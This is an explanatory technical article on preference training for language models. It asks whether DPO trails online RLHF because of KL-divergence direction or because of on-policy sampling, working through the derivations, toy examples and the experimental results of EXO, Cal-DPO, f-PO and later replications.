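# Offline DPO versus online RLHF: KL direction or on-policy sampling?

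## The shared objective, the two training methods and the two KL divergences

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) are two ways of training a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. In RLHF, the older method and the one OpenAI used for ChatGPT, developers first train a separate model to score answers. They then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to make the language model more likely to produce answers that score well. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) removed both steps and trained the language model directly on the comparisons, with a loss like that of an ordinary classifier. They derived this loss from the same objective that RLHF maximises, so in theory the two methods have the same best solution. In practice the trained models differ, and RLHF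 performed slightly better in several later comparisons.

One explanation for the difference is that DPO and RLHF fit the ideal model using opposite directions of the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and its value depends on which distribution comes first. On this account, DPO's direction spreads probability over all good answers, while RLHF's concentrates it on the best ones. The rival explanation attributes the difference to training on fresh answers from the model itself, together with updates that make bad answers less likely.

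### Preference pairs and the reward model

A language model writes text in tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each possible next token a probability. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. In reinforcement learning, a policy is anything that chooses actions with certain probabilities, and in this literature the policy is the language model being trained. π(y) is the probability that the policy answers a prompt with response y, and all the formulas below apply to one prompt at a time. Training starts from a fixed reference model, π_ref, which has usually already gone through supervised fine-tuning, which trains it to imitate good example answers.

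In the standard pipeline the supervised model writes two responses to each prompt and a person marks the better one. The preferred response is the chosen one, y₊, the other is the rejected one, y₋, and together they make a preference pair. Nobody gives a grade, so the data contain only comparisons. To get from comparisons to scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(y) and the chance of winning depends on the difference:

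P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z))

Equal rewards give a 50% chance. A lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these figures, and this property makes DPO possible.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes how developers usually build a reward model on this assumption. They take a language model, attach a small layer that outputs a single number, and train it to minimise −log σ(r(y₊) − r(y₋)), averaged over the pairs. The loss falls as the score of the chosen response, y₊, rises relative to that of the rejected response, y₋.

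### The objective and its optimum

RLHF then looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E_π[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here E_π means the average over responses that the policy itself writes, and the KL divergence between any two distributions P and Q is

KL(P‖Q) = E_P[log(P(y)/Q(y))]

The KL divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise. The second term of J therefore penalizes departures from the reference model, and β sets the weight of the penalty.

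Rafailov and colleagues give two practical reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that even with a perfect reward model and an exhaustive search, maximising reward alone would put all the probability on the single best response. Any probability placed elsewhere would lower the average reward. With the penalty, the solution is a distribution over many responses.

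That solution has an exact formula. Writing the penalty out as an average and gathering the terms gives

J(π) = −β·E_π[log( π(y) / (π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β)) )]

The denominator is nearly a probability distribution, except that its values do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and define the target distribution as

π*(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Putting Z·π*(y) in place of the denominator turns the objective into

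J(π) = β·log Z − β·KL(π‖π*)

Z depends on the reference model and the reward but not on the policy. Any change to the policy that raises J must therefore lower KL(π‖π*), and J is highest when that divergence is zero, at π = π*. The literature calls KL(π‖π*) the reverse KL because the policy comes first. RLHF is called a reverse-KL method only because of the identity linking J to this divergence.

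The target is the reference model with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β), then rescaled. If two responses are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by one unit, the target makes the better one 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1 and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. A response that the reference model almost never writes stays rare unless its reward is very high. Korbak and colleagues treat the formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a compact proof and notes that the mathematics is the same as in variational inference, a standard technique for approximating a distribution that one cannot sample from directly.

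All of this requires β to be above zero. In *Lecture 10* of a course on post-training, Lambert lists recent training recipes that drop the KL penalty, including those for the Chinese models GLM-5 and Kimi K3. Without the penalty, the identity above no longer holds, so the claim that RLHF is a reverse-KL method does not apply to these systems.

### What PPO does in each step

J is an average over text sampled from the policy. Because that text consists of discrete tokens, developers cannot differentiate directly through the sampling step, so they estimate the gradient of J from samples, usually with proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

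In each round of PPO, the policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores the complete responses. The algorithm subtracts the penalty token by token, as β times the log-ratio of the policy's probability to the reference model's. Another network, trained alongside the policy, predicts the score to expect from each point in the response. A token's advantage, A, is the outcome minus that prediction, so it is positive when the outcome is better than expected and negative when it is worse. The update raises the probability of tokens with positive advantage and lowers the probability of the rest.

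Generating text is slow, so PPO gets more than one update out of each batch; Lambert gives one to four gradient steps as common practice. After the first step the responses no longer come from quite the current policy. PPO corrects for this with the ratio ρ between a token's current probability and its probability when the policy wrote it, and maximises

min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

The clip function holds ρ between the two limits, so the gradient drops to zero once a token's probability has moved more than a fraction ε in the desired direction. PPO then discards the batch, and the updated policy generates a new one. REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, takes a single step per batch and doesn't use clipping.

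PPO maximises J only approximately, because the predicted scores contain errors, the clipping distorts the gradient, and runs stop long before convergence. Its objective is to minimise KL(π‖π*), but the policy at the end of a real run may be some way from the minimum.

### How DPO removes the reward model

DPO begins with the formula for π* and solves it for the reward:

r(y) = β·log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β·log Z

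On its own this is not much use, because Z is a sum over every possible response and is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and β·log Z is the same for both responses to a prompt. It cancels:

P(y₊ beats y₋) = σ( β·log(π*(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − β·log(π*(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) )

The right-hand side no longer contains a reward, only the unknown π* and the known reference model. Rafailov and colleagues then put the trainable policy π where π* stood and fit it by maximum likelihood, just as one would fit a reward model:

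L = −E[ log σ( β·log(π(y₊)/π_ref(y₊)) − β·log(π(y₋)/π_ref(y₋)) ) ]

The average is over stored preference pairs. The policy generates nothing during training, and there is no separate reward model. The quantity β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), known as the implicit reward, serves as the reward.

The gradient of this loss shows what an update does. Descending it moves the parameters in the direction

β·w·( ∇log π(y₊) − ∇log π(y₋) )

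which raises the chosen response and lowers the rejected one. The weight w is the probability that the implicit reward currently gives to the wrong answer winning. At the start the policy equals the reference model, both log-ratios are zero, and w is 0.5. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has since raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The margin between them, relative to the reference model, is now 5. The implied chance that the chosen response wins is σ(0.5), or 62%, and w has shrunk to 0.38. As Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of the same course, points out, the loss depends on nothing but this margin. It would have the same value if the chosen response had fallen by 1 and the rejected one by 6.

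Rafailov and colleagues justify replacing π* with a policy still in training by proving that, under mild assumptions, every reward function consistent with the Bradley-Terry model can be written as the implicit reward of some policy, up to a constant for each prompt that affects neither the preferences nor the optimum. Fitting the implicit reward therefore loses no generality in principle. However, the theorem allows any policy, including ones that a given neural network cannot represent.

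### The same optimum, different results

DPO's loss is lowest at π* if there are unlimited preference pairs covering every possible response, the preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the policy is flexible enough to represent any distribution. Under the same conditions, the reward model recovers the true reward up to a constant, and J is highest at the same π*. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) say in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that the methods all seek the same optimal policies but would need full coverage and infinite computation to reach them.

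Empirical results are mixed. In the original DPO experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Lambert reads the later literature as showing that DPO and its variants perform "a hair behind" reinforcement learning methods, though developers still use the DPO methods widely because they are much simpler to run.

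The deficit is puzzling because PPO uses no extra human information. It samples new responses, but the reward model that scores them learned about preferences only from the same pairs that DPO uses.

In the KL explanation, the problem is that the policy is not flexible enough to match π*, so the fit is a compromise that depends on the KL direction. In the explanation based on fresh samples and pushing down, the problem is incomplete coverage and finite training.

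### Forward and reverse KL

Swapping the two distributions in a KL divergence gives a different number. With the target and the policy in the two places,

forward KL = KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[log(π*(y)/π(y))]

reverse KL = KL(π‖π*) = E_π[log(π(y)/π*(y))]

Forward KL averages over the target's responses. It becomes very large if the policy almost never produces a response that the target often produces, so a policy that minimises it has to put some probability everywhere the target does. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own responses. It increases a lot if the policy often produces a response that the target almost never produces, but a good response that the policy never produces adds almost nothing to it. Forward KL is therefore usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a region of high probability.

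The part of the forward KL that depends on the policy is −E_π*[log π(y)], the ordinary loss for imitating samples from π*. Supervised fine-tuning therefore minimises a forward KL too, but its target is the distribution the example answers came from, which is not in general π*.

A very small language model makes the difference concrete. Its responses consist of two tokens, each either A or B, and the target gives AA and BB a probability of 0.49 each and AB and BA 0.01 each. Such a target arises if the reference model gives all four responses 0.25, β is 1, and matching tokens earn 3.89 more reward than mismatched ones. Now suppose that the policy has to pick its two tokens independently. It can choose how often each token is A, but it cannot make the second depend on the first, so no setting reproduces the target. The best it can do depends on the measure (divergences in nats, the unit that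 goes with natural logarithms):

| Distribution | AA | BB | AB | BA | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Policy with the smallest forward KL | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Policy with the smallest reverse KL | 0.953 | 0.001 | 0.023 | 0.023 | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The forward-KL solution chooses A or B with equal probability for each token, so it covers both good responses but writes a bad one half the time. The reverse-KL solution chooses A for each token with probability of about 0.976. It writes a good response 95% of the time, and that response is nearly always AA. By symmetry, swapping A and B gives an equally good solution that mostly writes BB.

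The two divergences have different minima here only because of the restriction on the policy. If the second token can depend on the first, the policy can pick A or B with equal probability and then repeat it with probability 0.98. This reproduces the target exactly, so both divergences fall to zero at the same policy. In *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024) argue that DPO amounts to a forward-KL fit and call its result "mean-seeking". They accept that the contrast depends on a restricted policy, and base it on what they call the expressivity gap between the target and the policies that a network can represent. Real language models condition each token on the earlier ones, so they do not have the toy policy's restriction. They may have subtler ones, since nothing guarantees that a network can represent π*, but the toy example cannot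 show how large the gap is for a model with billions of parameters.

KL direction can also matter by affecting how closely training approaches the minimum. In *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) trained models towards explicit target distributions using different divergences. On many targets, minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL, brought the policy closer to the target than minimising forward KL did, even when closeness was measured by forward KL. No policy in the family can have a lower forward KL than the forward-KL minimum, so training on forward KL must not have reached that minimum. A difference between two trained models therefore does not prove that their objectives have different minima.

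### The penalty and the distance to the target

RLHF involves two divergences that are easy to mix up. KL(π‖π_ref) is the penalty, a term that designers write into the objective to keep the policy near the reference model. KL(π‖π*) is the distance to the target, which nobody writes down and which emerges when one rearranges the whole objective. Both have the policy in first place, so people call both of them "the reverse KL". Lambert's lecture insists that they are "two different things", and the toy example shows how far apart they can be:

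| Policy | Average reward | Penalty to the reference model | Objective J | Distance to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-KL solution | 1.95 | 0 | 1.95 | 1.27 |
| Reverse-KL solution | 3.71 | 1.16 | 2.55 | 0.67 |
| The target itself | 3.81 | 0.60 | 3.22 | 0 |

The forward-KL solution happens to be identical to the reference model, so its penalty is zero. It is also the farthest of the three from the target. In each row, the objective and the distance to the target add up to log Z (3.22), as the identity implies when β = 1.

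The reverse-KL penalty in RLHF helps determine the target π*, and a penalty in the other direction would have produced a different target. Mode-seeking concerns only how a method approaches π*, so arguing that RLHF is mode-seeking because it has a reverse-KL penalty confuses the two divergences. DPO inherits the same penalty through π_ref and β in its loss, so the penalty cannot distinguish the two methods.

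### What can differ between methods

Tajwar and colleagues define the direction of the fit and also the other two properties in the dispute. On-policy sampling means that training draws new responses from the current policy, as PPO does in every round. Offline data is instead collected before training and never refreshed. Offline pairs need not resemble the policy's own responses. Lambert reports that the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 were trained on pairs from two outside models, with the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B.

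A negative gradient is the part of an update that explicitly lowers the probability of particular responses. In DPO, it acts on the rejected response in each pair. PPO and REINFORCE also have one, even though a reward model may give every response a positive score, because they compare each score with a baseline and make responses that fall below it less likely. In PPO these are low-scoring responses that the policy itself recently generated, whereas DPO pushes down whichever responses the data set marks as rejected.

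The direction of the KL and the source of the samples are separate choices, though they tend to go together. Lambert's statement in a lecture that the direction is "set by where the samples come from" is right for supervised fine-tuning and standard RLHF, but too strong as a general rule, because reweighting can turn an average over one distribution into an average over another. Go and colleagues lower the forward KL using only samples from the policy, by weighting each response by π*(y)/π(y). Their method, f-DPG, does the same for a family of divergences. Ji and colleagues' method, EXO, estimates a reverse KL from responses sampled from the supervised model, with weights based on the ratio between the policy's and the supervised model's probabilities. With either method, the weights become very uneven and the estimates noisy when the two distributions are far apart.

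| Method | Direction of the fit | Responses used in training | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Reverse KL to π* | Fresh, from the policy | Yes |
| DPO | In dispute | Stored pairs | Yes |
| Online DPO (the DPO loss on newly sampled and ranked pairs) | In dispute | Fresh, from the policy | Yes |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | Forward KL to the distribution of chosen responses | Stored | No |
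| f-DPG with forward KL | Forward KL to π* | Fresh, from the policy | Only after subtracting a baseline |
| EXO | Reverse KL to π* | From the supervised model | Yes |

PPO differs from DPO in where its samples come from, in its use of a separate reward model and, if Ji and colleagues are right, in the direction of the KL divergence it minimizes. If PPO outperforms DPO, either on-policy sampling or KL direction could therefore be the explanation. Online DPO keeps DPO's loss and changes where the responses come from, but it also needs a reward model or some other judge to rank the new pairs. Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses keeps DPO's stored data and removes the negative gradient, but it also changes the target.

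## The claim that DPO is a forward-KL fit: the exact-optimisation study of 2024

The claim that DPO fits the target by forward KL rests on a proof by Ji and colleagues. Their reverse-KL method, EXO (efficient exact optimisation), beat DPO by wide margins in their experiments. Some reference works now repeat the claim as settled. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for instance, describes DPO as optimising a forward KL and calls this "the wrong direction". The proof holds, but it concerns a generalised loss that differs from ordinary DPO in two ways, and some of the experiments changed more than the KL direction.

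### From two responses to K

Ordinary DPO compares two responses and treats the recorded choice as certain. Ji and colleagues relax both features. They draw K responses to each prompt from the reference model and let a reward model score all of them. The scores define a distribution over the K responses:

p_r(i) = exp(r(y_i)/β_r) / Σ_j exp(r(y_j)/β_r)

These probabilities are soft labels. They don't name one winner, but give each response a share that grows with its reward. The policy defines a second distribution over the same K responses:

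p_π(i) = (π(y_i)/π_ref(y_i))^β_π / Σ_j (π(y_j)/π_ref(y_j))^β_π

The generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy between the two:

L = −E[ Σ_i p_r(i)·log p_π(i) ]

If K is 2 and the label gives the chosen response a probability of 1, this is the ordinary DPO loss, with β_π as its β. The product of the two new constants, β_π and β_r, is the β of the RLHF objective. DPO sets β_π to β and β_r to 1, while PPO does the reverse. A perfectly flexible policy would reach the same optimum with any split of β.

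Theorem 3.3 in the paper states that as K grows without limit, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of a forward KL. The proof is short if β_π is 1 and β_r is β. The sum in the denominator of p_π is K times an average of π/π_ref over responses from the reference model. That average is 1, because multiplying π/π_ref by π_ref and summing over all responses gives the total probability of the policy. In the same way, the denominator of p_r approaches K·Z, where Z is the constant that normalises the target. So p_r(i) approaches π*(y_i)/(K·π_ref(y_i)), and these weights turn an average over the reference model into an average over the target:

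L → −E_π*[log π(y)] + constant

This is the forward KL up to a constant. In the limit, generalised DPO imitates samples from π*, which it gets by reweighting samples from the reference model.

When β_π is not 1, the theorem matches the target for β_r with a blend of the policy and the reference model, proportional to π^β_π·π_ref^(1−β_π). The main experiments set β_π to 0.1 or 0.5, so strictly speaking the result applies to this blend, not to the policy.

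The paper's experiments are also far from the limit. With β_r at 0.1, the value in all of its main reward-model experiments, one extra unit of reward multiplies a response's weight by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The experiments used K = 4 or 8, and so few samples give a very poor estimate of an average with such uneven weights. Ordinary DPO has K = 2 and no soft labels, so the theorem does not establish what it minimises.

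### EXO and the reverse KL

EXO uses the same two distributions and swaps them:

L_EXO = E[ KL(p_π‖p_r) ]

By Theorem 3.2, as K goes to infinity, the gradient of this loss becomes the gradient of the reverse KL, which is the gradient of the RLHF objective multiplied by −1/β_r. The proof uses the same substitution, but here p_π(i) approaches π(y_i)/(K·π_ref(y_i)), so the weights turn an average over reference-model samples into an average over the policy. EXO can therefore train toward the RLHF objective without sampling from the policy during training.

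With a small K, the two losses behave differently from the first update, before any limit on the policy's flexibility can matter. Suppose the reference model has written four responses with rewards of 2, 1, 0 and −1. At the start the policy equals the reference model, so p_π is 0.25 for each. The table shows how hard each loss pushes each response's log-ratio, β_π·log(π/π_ref), up or down:

| Reward | Generalised DPO, β_r = 1 | EXO, β_r = 1 | Generalised DPO, β_r = 0.1 | EXO, β_r = 0.1 |
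|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.39 | +0.38 | +0.75 | +3.75 |
| 1 | −0.01 | +0.13 | −0.25 | +1.25 |
| 0 | −0.16 | −0.13 | −0.25 | −1.25 |
| −1 | −0.22 | −0.38 | −0.25 | −3.75 |

EXO's initial push on a response is proportional to its reward minus the average reward of the four, as in a policy-gradient method with a baseline. Generalised DPO's push is p_r minus p_π. At β_r = 0.1 the soft labels are almost a hard label for the best response, so the loss pushes the second-best response down as hard as the worst. The overall size of the pushes matters little, because both methods used the Adam optimiser, which largely cancels it. The relative sizes of the pushes across responses matter more, since EXO uses all the reward differences and generalised DPO mostly uses only which response is best.

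### Why the direction should matter

The direction can change the minimum only if the policy cannot represent π*. To explain why it can't, Ji and colleagues cite a 2021 proof by Lin and colleagues that autoregressive models, which write one token at a time, cannot capture every distribution defined by scoring finished responses. π* is defined this way, and a score can be easy to compute when the matching next-token probabilities are not. To give the first token the right probability, the model has to account for the total weight of all the good responses that begin with it. If the reward depends on solving a puzzle, for example, the model may have to solve the puzzle to find a first move that leads to a solution, even if a finished solution is quick to check.

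This worst-case theorem shows that some targets are out of reach, but not that the targets in preference training are among them, or that the best available policy would be far from them. In the summarisation and dialogue experiments, the reward model and the policy both started from the same 2.8-billion-parameter network, so a network of that size could compute the score in one pass. The target also reweights a distribution that the policy represents exactly at the start of training. That helps most when the reweighting is mild, but the reweighting was not mild in these experiments because β was 0.05.

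The paper's illustration fits a single-peaked curve to a target with several peaks, but large language models are not limited to a single peak. The argument makes it plausible that the two minima differ somewhat for these models, but gives no estimate of the difference. It suggests that the difference should shrink as models become more flexible.

Other papers that accept the forward-KL reading explain the practical difference in other ways. *Cal-DPO* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) attributes it to limited data coverage. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (Kim, Bae and colleagues, 2025) names imperfect optimisation alongside limited capacity. Limited data coverage and imperfect optimisation can both occur even when the network is able to represent π*.

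### The experiments

The first experiment was a controlled task with a known reward. GPT-2 Large was trained to continue the opening words of IMDB film reviews so that the reviews were positive. The reward was the log-odds that a sentiment classifier gave to "positive". Ji and colleagues saved checkpoints during training and plotted each one's average reward against its KL divergence from the supervised model, where a better method gets more reward at the same divergence.

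EXO had the best curve, both when it trained directly on preference pairs and when it trained on scores from a learned reward model. Generalised DPO beat ordinary DPO when the number of responses per prompt, K, was four, but it got worse when K was eight, while EXO's curve stabilised as K rose. The authors interpret the decline as a sign of mean-seeking, since a larger K brings the loss closer to the forward KL. Their theory predicts this decline, but two values of K are weak evidence of a trend.

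The study also compared the trained policies directly with the target. For one prompt, it sampled 256 continuations from the supervised model and estimated their probabilities under the target, EXO and DPO. EXO matched the target closely on continuations that were likely under the supervised model, while DPO gave too much probability to unlikely ones. Results were similar for other prompts. However, these policies were trained in the preference-only setting, where the two losses differ in more than KL direction.

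The larger experiments used human preferences. Pythia-2.8B learned to summarise Reddit posts (the TL;DR data set) and to hold helpful conversations (the Anthropic-HH data set). GPT-4 compared each model's output with the supervised model's output and with the chosen response in the data. The win rates, in per cent, were:

| Method | Summaries, against supervised model | Summaries, against chosen response | Dialogue, against supervised model | Dialogue, against chosen response |
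|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, preferences only | 57.0 | 30.5 | 58.0 | 37.0 |
| EXO, preferences only | 83.0 | 55.0 | 73.0 | 51.0 |
| Generalised DPO, reward model | 70.0 | 41.0 | 75.5 | 49.0 |
| PPO, reward model | 77.0 | 52.0 | 66.5 | 52.0 |
| EXO, reward model | 88.5 | 64.0 | 83.5 | 60.0 |
| Best of 128 samples, reward model | 83.5 | 60.0 | 86.0 | 63.0 |

The last row involves no further training. The supervised model generates 128 responses and the reward model picks one. This takes too much compute for ordinary use, but it shows how much the reward model can improve the supervised model's output by selection alone.

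In a third task, ChatGLM2-6B learned to follow instructions from 83,000 human-labelled pairs and 49,000 further prompts. With a reward model, EXO beat DPO, PPO and the supervised model in direct comparisons. It led its closest competitor by 10% when GPT-4 judged the responses and by 5% when humans did, based on 900 human verdicts on 100 instructions.

### The comparison with a reward model

The study's best evidence for KL direction is the gap between 70.0 and 88.5 on summaries. Both methods trained on four responses per prompt from the same supervised model, scored by the same reward model. They shared β_π, β_r, the learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data. Neither method generated new responses during training, so on-policy sampling cannot explain the gap. Both can also lower the probability of bad responses, as the four-response example shows. They differ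 in design in the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence.

The gap is also too large to come from the choice of prompts that GPT-4 judged. There were 100 prompts, so each of these win rates has a standard error of about three to five points. The eight-point gap in dialogue, between 75.5 and 83.5, could be chance, however. The reward model compared outputs on 512 prompts and ranked the methods in the same order on both tasks, although both policies had trained on its scores. The paper gives only one figure per method, so variation between training runs is unknown.

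Tuning is a more serious concern. DPO and EXO used the same settings, but the appendix justifies them with tests of EXO alone. In dialogue, EXO's win rate against the supervised model ranged from 76.5% to 83.5% as the split between β_π and β_r changed, with their product held at 0.05. The main experiments used the split that was best for EXO. Generalised DPO may have a different best split, so a fair test would have tuned each method separately.

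Even if KL direction accounts for the whole gap, limited capacity need not be the reason. With K = 4, the gradients of the two losses follow different patterns from the first step, and EXO extracts more information from the same scores. That would help even a network that could represent π* perfectly, if it had only one pass through the data.

PPO's win rate on summaries was 77.0%, compared with 88.5% for EXO. KL direction cannot explain this gap, because both methods minimise the reverse KL. PPO also drew fresh samples from its own policy, which should be an advantage if on-policy sampling matters, yet it lost to EXO, which used stored samples. Ji and colleagues attribute PPO's difficulties to the high variance of its gradient estimates. PPO also ran with β at 0.1, twice the penalty of EXO, and received about ten trials of tuning on the human-preference data sets. When EXO placed the whole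 penalty where PPO places it, with β_π at 1, its win rate against the chosen dialogue responses was only 52.0%, the same as PPO's. Differences in implementation and settings can therefore change win rates by around ten points in this study, more than half of the gap credited to KL direction.

### The preference-only version

The gap between 57.0 and 83.0 is larger still but harder to interpret. Without a reward model, EXO has only a pair of responses and a label for the preferred one. It can't use a label of 100% for the chosen response, because the reverse KL would then be infinite for any policy that gives the rejected response any probability. Ji and colleagues therefore smooth the label, giving the chosen response 1 − ε and the rejected one ε.

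Let u be β_π times the margin relative to the reference model, and let p = σ(u) be the implied probability that the chosen response wins. The slopes of the two losses with respect to u are:

EXO: p(1 − p)(u − u*), where u* = log((1 − ε)/ε)

DPO: p − 1

EXO's slope is zero at u = u*, so training has a finite target for the margin and lowers the margin if it overshoots. DPO's slope is always negative, so training keeps raising the margin, though more and more weakly. The appendix sets ε to 0.001 for EXO, which puts u* at 6.9. With β_π at 0.5, as in the summary and dialogue experiments, the target margin is 13.8.

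DPO did not receive the same smoothing. The appendix says that all hyperparameters were the same for both methods, but it lists ε only for EXO, and the DPO baseline is the plain loss. The next table shows what this could have changed, with positive numbers for an upward push on u:

| u | Plain DPO | DPO with ε = 0.001 | EXO with ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.982 | 0.981 | 0.193 |
| −2 | 0.881 | 0.880 | 0.935 |
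| 0 | 0.500 | 0.499 | 1.727 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.118 | 0.515 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.051 |
| 6.9 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |

Smoothing would have made almost no difference to DPO until its margins were already large, whereas in EXO ε affects the push at every margin through u*. EXO also pushes weakly on pairs that the policy very confidently ranks the wrong way, where DPO pushes hardest. This could protect EXO from mislabelled pairs.

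The choice of ε also changes the target. Suppose that over many similar pairs people prefer one kind of response 70% of the time. DPO's average loss is lowest when the policy's implied probability is also 70%, or u = 0.85. For EXO, the average slope of the loss over both labels is p(1 − p)(u − (2q − 1)u*), where q is the share of people who prefer that kind of response. With q = 0.7, the minimum is at u = 2.76, or a probability of 94%. The preference-only version of EXO therefore turns a moderate preference into a strong one, much as a smaller β would. Kim and colleagues make the general point that the pairwise simplification behind this loss no longer has π* as its optimum.

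The preference-only comparison changed both the target and the KL direction, and a sharper target alone could raise win rates. The comparison with a reward model avoids this problem because both losses use the same soft labels.

The original paper is a better source for implementing the pairwise loss than *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*. The guide's formula is the DPO loss with the policy and the reference model swapped, so minimising it would make the rejected response more likely.

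### Cal-DPO and f-PO

Xiao and colleagues accept the forward-KL reading, but note that DPO's loss constrains only the margin between the chosen and rejected responses. Their method, Cal-DPO, therefore adds two squared terms that pull log(π/π_ref) towards 1/(2β) for the chosen response and towards −1/(2β) for the rejected one.

Their first theorem concerns the DPO-like part of the loss, in an idealised form averaged over all the reference model's responses. It proves that this part minimises the forward KL and nevertheless has a negative gradient. The weight on each response is

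π*(y)/π_ref(y) − π(y)/π_ref(y)

and it is negative whenever the policy gives a response more probability than the target does. A forward-KL method can therefore push responses down, so one cannot infer the direction of the fit from the presence of a negative gradient. In the exact average the subtracted part contributes nothing, because the policy's probabilities always sum to one. With a finite number of samples it does affect the updates. On this basis Xiao and colleagues list DPO as having a negative gradient but not a reverse KL, whereas Tajwar and colleagues class DPO as mode-seeking.

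The second theorem states that the full Cal-DPO loss is an upper bound on the reverse KL, and the authors conclude that their method is mode-seeking like RLHF. The inequality needs at least an added constant. For two responses that are equally likely under the reference model, with r/β equal to ½ and −½, the reverse KL at π = π* is zero but the printed loss is about −0.10. Even if the bound were valid, the conclusion would not follow, because a restricted policy that minimises an upper bound on the reverse KL need not minimise the reverse KL.

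Han, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *f-PO*, place DPO and EXO at the two ends of a family of losses with a parameter α. The loss is close to EXO when α is near 0 and close to DPO when α is near 1. They call DPO the reverse-KL case, the opposite of the usual name, because they write the policy first in the general formula.

When Han and colleagues varied α on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B, the win rate changed smoothly and was highest at 0.1, close to EXO. This supports the view that the EXO end is better for that model and data set, although these runs used the same pairwise simplification, with its altered target. They copied the EXO and DPO baselines from the original study, so their results don't replicate EXO's lead over DPO. They also list EXO's score on summaries as 84.5, but the original study reported 88.5, which is higher than f-PO's 87.5.

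With models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best reported values of α lie between 0.925 and 0.99, close to the DPO end. These runs started from SimPO, a variant of DPO that drops the reference model and divides log-probabilities by length. Setting α slightly below 1 improved on SimPO's length-corrected score by 0.6 to 2.2 points on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. The shift toward DPO at this size fits the prediction that KL direction matters less as models become more flexible. But the data and the form of the loss changed along with the size, so the runs can't isolate the effect of capacity.

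### Independent tests

Two groups ran DPO and EXO side by side in 2025. Kim and colleagues used the same model and the same dialogue data set as the original study, in the preference-only setting, and gave both losses the same supervised model, β, learning rate and batch size. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, trained larger models with three random seeds each and searched over seven learning rates. In the table, the Pythia figures are win rates against the supervised model, and the others are win rates on AlpacaEval 2 with standard deviations across seeds:

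| Study | Model | Training responses | DPO | EXO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Dialogue data set | 58.0 | 73.0 |
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-2.8B | Dialogue data set | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| Chen and colleagues | Mistral-7B, supervised | Other models | 25.1 ± 6.8 | 21.8 ± 4.1 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | Other models | 33.7 ± 2.5 | 26.5 ± 3.3 |
| Chen and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | The model's own | 64.2 ± 1.0 | 64.8 ± 1.7 |

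In Kim and colleagues' experiment, EXO scored about the same as in the original study, but DPO scored 13.5 points higher than it had there, and the gap between them disappeared. Xiao and colleagues' DPO baseline was also much stronger, at 69.3% on dialogue and 71.2% on summaries, compared with 58.0% and 57.0% in Ji and colleagues' original study. The figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different supervised models and evaluation details. Still, the most likely explanation is that the original DPO baseline was weak and that this accounted for much of EXO's preference-only lead.

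Kim and colleagues found that EXO's responses were less varied than DPO's, with an entropy of 2.32 against 2.80. They attribute this to weaker mode-covering. The pairwise loss's sharper target would also make responses less varied.

Chen and colleagues' first two comparisons put EXO at a disadvantage, because its theory assumes that the responses come from the supervised model, and the responses they used came from other language models. The third comparison comes much closer to meeting that assumption, and the two methods tied in it. The EXO loss they print also differs from the original formula, so their runs may have tested a slightly different method.

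Chen and colleagues also interpret DPO as maximum-likelihood estimation, but they derive this differently. They treat the chosen response as a sample from π* and use the rejected one to help estimate a normalising constant. More rejected responses should therefore improve the estimate, but going from one to three randomly selected ones raised the AlpacaEval win rate of the Llama supervised model only from 33.7% to 34.4%. They did not see the decline that Ji and colleagues found on the film reviews, but they used no more than four responses in total, with hard labels.

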